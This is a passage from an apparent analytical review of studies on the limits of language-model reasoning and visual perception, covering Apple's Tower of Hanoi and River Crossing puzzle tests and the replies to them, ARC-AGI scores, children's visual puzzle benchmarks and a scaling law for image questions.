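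The same model's score also varied across the 50 versions of the test, often by as much as 15 points between the best and worst. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version had only 100 questions and occasional random slips could produce a spread of that size. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 would typically be about 18 points apart.

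Irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. When Mirzadeh's team added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, like the remark about the five small kiwis, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by 65.7 points for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. These drops are too large to be chance, and difficult arithmetic can't explain them because the sums stayed the same. The models seem to have treated every number in the problem as part of the calculation. But all of them date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview, the only full-sized reasoning model tested, had the smallest drop.

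### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 another Apple team, with Mirzadeh among its members, turned to the size of problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted mathematics competitions as a test. Human contestants had done better on the 2025 round of one American competition than on the 2024 round, but models had done worse, which suggested that the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. The team chose four puzzles whose size it could adjust:

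- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap ends by sliding forward or by jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
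- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. It collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

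Shojaee and colleagues highlighted three other results. Near the point of collapse, the models used fewer tokens for thinking, even though they had plenty left. When the prompt included the solution procedure, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude could make over 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, which the team suspected was because examples of River Crossing are scarcer on the web. The team concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

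### Listing the moves and knowing the procedure

Much of the argument that followed depends on how the Tower of Hanoi grows. To move n discs, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, this gives

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the procedure stays the same and fits in a few lines of code.

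*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, used this difference to argue against Apple's conclusion. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves needs about 41,000 tokens for twelve discs, 82,000 for thirteen and 328,000 for fifteen. Apple allowed 64,000, so the list doesn't fit for thirteen discs or more. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

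Lawsen's other main objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's simulator had marked every model wrong for failing to solve these versions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also thought the study less important than its reception suggested. He saw it as a more thorough version of the usual trick questions, with puzzles that a tester can enlarge until the models run out of output tokens.

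### Apple's answer

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain the second change by saying that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where the puzzle in fact has no solution. They maintain that neither change affects the main finding.

Apple's researchers have a good case on the Tower of Hanoi. A full solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance, and models were already failing at that size. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid getting too long. But cutting an answer short would not put a mistake near its beginning, and Apple's simulator typically found the first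 mistake around move 40 of 255 for eight discs and within the first 100 or so moves for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in how models pick tokens caused the failures. They turned it off for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so that the model always produced its most probable token, and it failed at eight discs. With randomness on, it solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and failed completely only at nine. This rules out random picking as the main cause, but not small errors in the model's probabilities, which remain when the randomness is off.

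In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a separate group, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position already reached. This kept each answer short, but Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs upwards and usually making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

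Results on the River Crossing puzzle were very different once researchers left out the impossible cases. Gemini had little trouble with boats for two or four people, even with 100 pairs and about 200 moves. It struggled with four pairs, and especially five, in a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Apple's fallback argument was that the models it tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards in a boat for two. Gemini's success with two-person boats suggests that this weakness was specific to certain models of early 2025 and not a fundamental barrier.

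Apple's team also defends its decision not to let models write code. It compares the puzzles to an exam on integration, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The Tower of Hanoi program is also a textbook exercise that models have probably seen many times, so reproducing it proves little. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's experiment, and answering it would require testing models on a problem whose solution isn't in any textbook.

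### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended Apple's method to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. As in Apple's study, accuracy was high on small puzzles and then fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

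They take the abruptness as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, because real reasoning should get worse gradually. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this inference, because errors compound over the moves, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% and twelve discs 2%, so its success would collapse over four extra discs even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. The failure to carry gains from one puzzle to another is better evidence for their view.

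*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the explanation that small random errors accumulate over many steps. It describes a ten-disc test that shuffled the discs' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the curve matched what accumulating errors would produce. The match doesn't prove that these errors caused the collapse, but it makes the collapse alone poor evidence that the models lack reasoning.

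*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests more recent models on a different task, which meets Apple's objection about textbook solutions. The task uses a randomly generated hidden rule that turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule consists of many terms, each of which is "on" when certain bits are all 1, and the output is 1 when an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the first g terms and 32 new rows with their outputs. To find the next term, it must calculate what the known terms contribute to each row's output, remove that contribution, and see which three of twelve bits explain what is left. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

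| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

About half the known terms matter in any given row, so with 127 of them the model has to get roughly 2,000 small checks right. Neither model could do this reliably in its own reasoning, but both could write a program that did it, even though the rule was random and appears in no textbook. In a further experiment with two small Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in view but no longer let the models run it. Accuracy on the next term fell below 1%, so the models needed the computer to do the calculation even when they could see the method.

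This result counts against part of Apple's argument. Shojaee and colleagues doubt that a model that can't follow a long series of steps could write complex code or coordinate tools. But at least on this task, access to tools took two models from almost complete failure to near-perfect performance.

### ARC-AGI

Unlike Apple's puzzles, which state their rules, the ARC-AGI tests require the solver to discover them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as "fill every enclosed shape", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules that combine several steps or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the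 grids with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and is scored on how efficiently it does so compared with people.

People are not perfect at these tests either. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that online participants solved 64% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks on average. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, but the average participant still solved only about 60%. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation reports that people can solve every game, but this refers to human testers as a group. Someone comparing a model with "human performance" can therefore use a figure of 60% or 100%, which greatly affects the result.

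Models took five years to make headway on the first version. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and then an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 76% that December, under the test's normal limit on computing costs. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models scored only a few per cent in the spring of 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, according to the foundation, the best score at launch was 0.5%. OpenAI published these scores with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

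| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 99.9% |

The first two columns are a good reason for caution. Sol and Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on both grid tests but only 7.8% and 30.2% on the games. Someone who took the grid scores as a measure of general skill at learning new rules would have expected better results on the games. But the third column shows that such a gap can close quickly, since ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to nearly solved in under six months.

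How close ARC-AGI-3 is to being solved depends on the harness used to test the model. On the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation published a score of 62.7% from its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. These features control what information the model can still access as a game goes on. A long game produces many observations, and a model that loses track of an early discovery has to make it again. OpenAI says its version changes two settings to match real use better, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

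Both runs used the same weights, so the 37-point difference comes from the surrounding software. Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%, and it shows that Astra is a much better model even with generic support. OpenAI's table exaggerates the difference by setting 99.9% beside 30.2%. Given the 99.9% score, Astra's weights are evidently good enough for nearly perfect play if the software handles its memory well. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, though the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

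The weaker result is more relevant to narrow scaling. A sceptic can reasonably say that a person needs no specially designed software to remember what happened ten minutes ago. The 99.9% result is legitimate if scaling is understood broadly, because a better memory system is one of the additions companies are expected to make.

### Faults that have faded and faults that remain

Two surveys from 2026 collect hundreds of studies of how language models reason, though most of the evidence in them is older. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) cover more than 300 papers, and their count by year stops at 2025. They list recurring faults such as made-up reasoning steps, poor performance on unfamiliar problems and unreliable checking of a model's own work. They also warn that an apparent gain in reasoning may come from better prompting, retrieval or checking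 software. This warning fits the two scores for Astra well.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, call some faults fundamental, meaning that they arise from the design of language models and affect many tasks. One is a weakness in working memory, which in people is the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Models are more prone than people to confuse an outdated fact with its newer replacement. Song and colleagues cite research that attributes such failures to how transformers spread their attention over the text and to training models to predict the next token.

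Some faults that looked equally deep have faded without a change in the models' basic design. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can link statements of the form "A is equivalent to B" and "B is equivalent to C". DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning could barely get past a single link. With reasoning on, it and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each had an error rate of about 1% on the largest problems.

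Models have also become much better at carrying out long procedures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Earlier models also made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own previous mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but the newer reasoning models did not have the problem. Broad scaling therefore succeeded where narrow scaling had failed, which is direct evidence against the sceptics' third premise for at least one fault.

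Progress on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, is harder to judge. Song and colleagues report in their survey that GPT-3 failed most of the standard tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many of them. Small changes in wording still caused errors in the newer models, which also had trouble using the beliefs they inferred to predict behaviour. Because o1-mini dates from 2024, these results show that the problems remained in the first reasoning models, but not whether they persist now. The same limit applies to most of the survey's findings on working memory and on sensitivity to the order of information.

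The collapse on long calculations without tools is the fault with the best evidence that it persists. Utsho and colleagues found it when they tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Koplow and colleagues found it in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Neither group tested Astra.

### Missing reasoning or unreliable execution

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, which can suffer from tiredness, distraction or limited memory. Similarly, a model that gets a problem wrong may lack a method for solving it, or it may have a method and slip while carrying it out, as people who know how to do long division sometimes do.

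Defenders of a model can misuse this distinction by calling every failure a slip, so researchers need tests that could show either kind of failure. Shojaee and colleagues ran such a test by putting the procedure in the prompt. This should have helped if the models had failed because they could not work out what to do. It made no difference, which suggests that the models failed in execution, although the team treats the result as evidence of a deeper limit on reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) describes a more precise version of the test, which also supplies the best strategy but requires the model to write down each move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose correctly but lost track of the discs.

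The evidence so far suggests that failures on the long Tower of Hanoi and the hidden-rule task come mostly from unreliable execution. The error over the small kiwis and the two copies of Gemini moving discs back and forth look more like missing reasoning, since neither involved a long calculation or an illegal move. These more serious failures come from 2024 and 2025 models. The execution failures continued into 2026. Running code removes most of them where a problem can be turned into a program, but much everyday reasoning, such as weighing up a colleague's motives, can't be turned into one.

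People also fail at many of these tasks, which matters because the question is whether models reach human level. Even with pencil and paper, few people would list 1,023 moves or do 2,000 small checks without a mistake. Psychologists have long studied puzzles like River Crossing partly because people make so many wrong moves in them. Song and colleagues point out that some faults in models resemble well-known human biases, such as giving too much weight to the first number mentioned. A model that shares such a bias may still be at human level.

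Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, rejects this defence of the models. He argues that we build computers to do reliably what people cannot. That is a reasonable standard for a tool, but it is higher than human level. A stronger sceptical reply is that people and models fail in different places. Someone who makes a mistake in the Tower of Hanoi can usually see the discs and correct it, and would be unlikely to make two thousand correct moves and then misread a remark about small fruit.

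It is hard to say whether that difference is as large as it seems. Apple's researchers tested no people on the kiwi problems or the four puzzles, so their results don't measure a gap between models and people. A fair comparison would give both the same new problems and equivalent materials. People would get pencil and paper if the model may write out its reasoning, and both would get a computer if the model may run code. ARC-AGI comes closest to this because its organisers tested people, and on its two grid versions the best models now score well above the average participant.

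## Visual tests against adults and children

ARC-AGI's coloured grids convert easily into rows of numbers, so a model can solve them without processing an image. Photographs and drawings are harder to replace with text, and multimodal models can do better on college-level questions about them than on puzzles designed around what young children can do. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images from 30 subjects, while a preview version scored 49.7% on the children's puzzles.

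Part of this mismatch comes from MMMU itself. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models scored up to 42.9% on MMMU without the images. Someone who knows enough chemistry can often guess what the diagram in a chemistry question must show. A high score on a knowledge test with pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model sees well, and several groups have written tests in which knowledge helps little.

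### Puzzles for young children

Chen's team released its test, BabyVision, in January 2026. The team drew up 22 types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The puzzles fall into four groups: spotting small differences, following lines, picturing objects in three dimensions, and recognising patterns. The team chose about 100 example images and found around 4,000 similar ones by searching the web. Annotators discarded images that relied on reading or cultural knowledge and wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable one. Two experts then checked each question independently, and the final test contains 388 on which both agreed.

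Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first among the models with 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. These are launch scores, which later models have improved on. The averages hide large differences between types of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
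| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connect the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Trace curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Every model did badly at counting blocks, where some blocks are hidden and their presence must be inferred. Gemini did well on one kind of line tracing and badly on another. But there are only about 18 puzzles per type on average, so the score for any one type is a rough estimate.

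To compare models with children, the team gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children had one 45-minute class period. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four puzzles on a test this short, so a different choice of puzzles could have changed the comparison noticeably. The children never attempted the other 368 puzzles, so Gemini's 49.7% on the full set can't be matched to an age.

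Models do better on visual questions from school exams. In *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested 45 models on 701 multiple-choice questions with very little text, taken from end-of-primary exams in Zambia and entrance exams for state boarding schools in India. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 78% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 9 points lower on questions that involved folding, 6 points lower with reflection and 5 points lower with rotation.

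Huti and colleagues argue that a model needs to reach 94% to be useful in a classroom. That figure is the share of questions on which three adult markers all chose the same answer, after the researchers had dropped 34 questions without a clear majority. For pupils, they cite a study in which children aged 9 to 12 scored between 73% and 81% on tests of recognising objects' features, and between 55% and 72% on spatial tests. The children took different tests from the models, so we can't rank Gemini against them, but its 78% could well be near the level of an ordinary eleven-year-old. The models' average accuracy fell from 38% on clean images to about 30% on images with obvious photocopying flaws, and the best models lost the most.

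### Losing what words describe badly

Chen and colleagues think that models fail these puzzles because they translate an image into language before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever language describes badly, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this the "verbalization bottleneck". In one puzzle, crossing lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A child can follow each line with a finger, but Gemini described the cup's line in words, saying that it curved down, formed the outermost path on the left, ran along the bottom and went up to the green bin. At some crossing the model had switched to another line, and it assigned the cup to the apple core's bin and the apple core to the cup's.

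A training experiment gives the diagnosis some support. The team trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles, which raised its BabyVision score from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on following lines did not improve (10.8% before training, 9.6% after). The team thinks this is because such training mostly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which is little use for following a line.

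But the design of these models doesn't force them to turn a picture into words, since they can in principle draw on the image patches at every step of their reasoning. The team also tried a version of the test in which image generators drew their answers onto the picture. If words were the only obstacle, drawing should have helped with mazes and tangled lines, but Nano Banana Pro, the best of three generators, scored 18.3% overall and 0% on both of those tasks. This does not refute the diagnosis, because the generators are different models and a drawn route had to match the correct one exactly, but it suggests that changing the form of the answer is not enough.

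### Pictures that need more than one look

People usually solve a hard visual problem by fixing on one spot, guessing what comes next, then moving their eyes to check. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test made up of such problems. Its 17 tasks, with five pictures each, include counting the closed loops in a tangle, finding the way through a hedge maze, and finding every fabric patch with the same outline as a template. A program draws each figure with random positions and shapes, so the researchers know the exact answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene.

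GPT-5.5 did best of the models, with 9 of the 85 items correct (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got three right. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5 got two items right with its reasoning switched off, and also got two right when the researchers left out the picture. A score of 10.6% is compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 19% on a test this small. The ranking of the models therefore means little, but the gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

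Models undercounted, and they missed a larger share in more crowded scenes. When comparing two panels, they tended to report no difference, and GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at medium effort and above. Three tasks required listing, in order, what a path meets. On these, models usually went wrong at the first or second step, and no answer in 18 test runs was completely correct.

Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of active looking, but the path results only partly fit that explanation. A model that saw the start of a rope clearly and then failed to look again should get the first few points right before straying from it. Going wrong immediately suggests that the model never had a usable picture of the rope. The score is also weak evidence of how models handle ordinary photographs, because the researchers designed the tasks so that no short description of a picture would contain the answer.

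### What a picture leaves out

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these tests on current models, with 522 tasks about 288 images and 234 silent video clips. Viewers have to infer each answer from what they see, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, why someone stops running for a bus, or which of several hot-air balloons still needs the most inflating.

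Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and reviewers cut these to 522 (15%) over three rounds. They rejected a task if enlarging part of the picture would make the answer obvious, if it needed calculation or specialist knowledge, or if the reviewers did not all agree on the answer.

Each task has one or more criteria, and an answer is correct only if it meets all of them. In one clip, a woman takes pieces of work from the other workers, examines them and hands them back, and the question is why. An answer that called her an inspector failed because it left out that she returned the pieces. The rule is strict, but 71.5% of the tasks have only one criterion, so it cannot account for most of the gap between models and people.

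Twenty annotators scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41.6%. Most models did worst on social questions, where even Astra scored only 46.1%.

Without the images and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, mostly by guessing correctly on questions with two possible answers. This probably understates what guessing can achieve, because the model was instructed in that run not to guess if it lacked information. Even so, Astra clearly gets most of its correct answers from the images and videos.

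### More reasoning and better tools

Longer reasoning helped only modestly, which suggests that the models' errors come more from poor vision than from reasoning too briefly. On ActiveVision, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score from 2.4% to only 10.6%, while the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, moving from the lowest to the highest effort setting added about 11 points for Astra, 6 for Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

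The effect was also uneven. Astra's accuracy at working out past events from visible traces fell from 64% to 50% between two of the higher settings. The drop amounts to seven of 50 tasks, each attempted once, so chance may explain much of it. Astra scored 22% on judging what someone or something could reach at both the lowest and the highest setting.

Tools helped more. Both groups let models write and run code, enlarge parts of a picture and look again. The figures for Humanity's Sixth Sense cover a subset of 388 tasks:

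| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| ActiveVision | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| ActiveVision | Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% |

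On ActiveVision, code worked best for matching shapes, which a program can do by measuring them. No model correctly counted any of the tangles of loops. The programs also made mistakes on realistic textures that the models did not detect. In a hedge maze, Claude's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it, and Claude accepted the drawing after viewing it. People would usually see this mistake at a glance, but a model with poor visual perception can't check its own code visually. The attempts took 12 to 15 minutes per item and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

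On Humanity's Sixth Sense, tools mostly corrected answers that depended on a small or brief clue. Across the four models, errors from missing the decisive clue fell from 154 to 110. Depth errors, where a model assumes that two things that overlap in the picture are lined up in space, fell only from 102 to 101.

One task requires inferring depth from light and shadow. A lightbulb hangs above a bald man in red glasses, and the question is where it would end up relative to his body if it fell. The answer is behind him, because the bulb puts a sheen on the top of his head but does not light his face or cast a shadow under his chin. Claude Opus 5 got this right on all three attempts without tools.

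With tools, the model enlarged the bulb, the head and the glasses, measured the brightness of the pixels to find the bulb's centre, and drew a vertical red line down from it. The line ran through the man's head, so the model concluded that the bulb would hit him. It noted that the bulb might hang half a metre behind him, but dismissed this because it misread the light on his forehead. Its measurements were precise, but measuring a flat picture this way couldn't show how far away the bulb was.

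### How fair the comparison with people is

The human scores come from small groups of careful adults who do not represent the general population: 16 graduates for BabyVision, three people for ActiveVision and 20 annotators for Humanity's Sixth Sense. The choice of questions also favours people. Reviewers for BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense kept only questions on which they agreed, which makes a high human score likely. The exact size of the gap therefore depends partly on this selection. Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group of annotators does not make an inference universal.

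Some of the reference answers are debatable. When asked what caused a pile of debris, Astra suggested that an earthquake had toppled some gravestones. The reference answer is that the image doesn't reveal the cause, although the question implies that it does. When asked who in a meeting was paying the least attention, Astra picked a man looking at the camera, while the reference answer is a woman looking down. Many people might agree with Astra there. But the annotators matched the reference answers 93% of the time, so cases like these cannot explain a 40-point gap.

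Video puts some models at another disadvantage. Astra receives two still frames per second, up to a limit of 500. In the longest clip (28 minutes), it therefore receives one frame about every three seconds, and a short event can fall between frames. When Astra was given only ten frames per clip, its score on the videos dropped from 51.7% to 33.8%. Still images do not have this problem, and on those Astra scored 55.6%, against 94.1% for people.

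The automated judges look reliable. Claude Opus 5 graded Humanity's Sixth Sense by comparing each answer with the criteria and the reference answer. When models from OpenAI and Google regraded the answers of five systems, every pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of them, and the ranking stayed the same. This agreement supports the grading, but it doesn't test the reference answers, which all three judges took as correct. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max graded BabyVision, and its grades matched those of human graders. ActiveVision needs no judge because only exact matches with the correct answer count.

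Several of the researchers have commercial interests. Employees of Alibaba, Moonshot AI and StepFun co-wrote BabyVision, which tested their companies' models, but those models did poorly and Google's came first. Scale AI, which produced Humanity's Sixth Sense with Elorian, sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from finding weaknesses that new data might fix, which is a reason for others to repeat the work. ActiveVision, by researchers at the University of Southern California, found an even larger gap.

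### Faulty sight or faulty reasoning

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. They attribute 53% to perception errors, in which the model misread something visible, such as which way a fish is facing. Another 41% involve unseen facts, where the model missed or misread something the scene only implies, such as a person's motive. Only 5% are failures of logic, in which the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that poor reasoning is only a small part of the problem.

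There are good reasons to doubt the assigned causes. The reviewers had already removed tasks that needed calculation, which left few chances for logical errors. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes after reading the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Astra's answers averaged only 40 tokens, which is often too short to tell whether the model missed a clue or saw it and failed to use it.

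The boundaries between the categories are also disputable. Guo and colleagues count errors in judging size, fit and depth as perception, and these make up 21% of the failures. Counting them as spatial reasoning instead would raise the share for reasoning from 5% to about 27%. Another 21% of the failures come from missing the decisive clue, which they count under unseen facts. If the clue was visible, missing it is arguably a failure of perception, and counting it that way would raise the share for perception to about 75%. Most people would also describe working out a motive from someone's behaviour as reasoning.

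Even allowing for these objections, faulty step-by-step logic is rarely the main problem on these tasks. More often, the models start by misjudging what is in the scene, how big things are, what is behind what, or what has just happened. Under the earlier definition of a world model, they have the state wrong. Better logic cannot correct that, which may be why extra reasoning helped so little. The tests therefore support the sceptics' first premise more on world models than on reasoning.

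These tests don't show whether the models' failures come from the vision encoder or the language part. If they come from the encoder, a better one might fix much of the problem, and that would count as scaling in the broad sense. If they come from the language part, sceptics of scaling have a stronger case.

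## Whether visual errors shrink as models grow

The sceptics' third premise is that scaling will not fix failures like these. A single test of one model can't show whether that is true, but researchers can compare small and large models from the same family, which share much of their design and training, or compare a company's model with its successor. So far, visual errors have declined slowly with size within a family, and larger models sometimes make new ones, but scores on the same test have risen quickly from one generation to the next.

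### A scaling law for questions about images

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, took the form of the scaling law that Hoffmann's team had used for training and applied it to finished models. They tested 26 models from two openly released families, QwenVL and InternVL, whose language parts range from 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four benchmarks of high-resolution images. The team resized each image to several sizes, from 224 pixels up to 8K, to vary the number of visual tokens (the pieces of encoded image) that reached the language part. They then fitted this formula:

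L = E + A/N^α + B/R^β

L is the share of questions a model gets wrong, N is the number of parameters in its language part, and R is the number of visual tokens. E is again the error floor.

Because the terms add, a larger language part does not reduce B/R^β, the error from receiving too little visual detail. The team also tried a formula that multiplies the two terms, so that enough of either resource would remove all the error above the floor. That formula's squared error on the 650 measurements was 53% larger than the additive formula's.

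For InternVL, the median α is 0.19, so halving the size term takes a language part about 38 times as large. For QwenVL, the median is 0.59, so it takes a language part about three times as large. But QwenVL gains slowly from extra detail. Its median β is 0.17, so halving the detail term takes about 59 times as many visual tokens. QwenVL's α is rough because the median leaves out three of eight fits that hit the edge of the range the team allowed. Including them raises it to 0.78. InternVL's β is especially hard to measure. Its software cuts each image into at most twelve tiles and chooses the number mainly from the image's shape, so a sharper image usually produces no more tokens than a blurry one.

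Zhao and colleagues combine this law with a formula for computing requirements to work out how best to reduce visual errors when a developer can use more computing power per question. With QwenVL's median exponents, the best use of ten times the computing power is about nine times as many visual tokens and a language part less than twice as large. For InternVL, a model family with the same general design, nearly all of the increase should go to the language part.

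### Questions that stay wrong

The team fitted the law separately to perception and reasoning questions for each model series and benchmark, which gave 40 floors. The median floor for both kinds of question was 0.1%, the lowest value the fitting allowed. The floor was 20% or more in a fifth of the perception fits and a third of the reasoning fits.

The results for individual questions are less encouraging. The team followed each question through every size and resolution of a model series, which produced 19,890 records. The models were almost always right in 20% of these records, had intermediate accuracy in 49%, and averaged below 20% accuracy in the remaining 31%. In this low-accuracy group, the probability that the models assigned to the correct option was only 0.014 higher in the quarter of settings that used the most compute than in the quarter that used the least, compared with a rise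 of 0.239 in the middle group. The probability rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of the low-accuracy records and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%.

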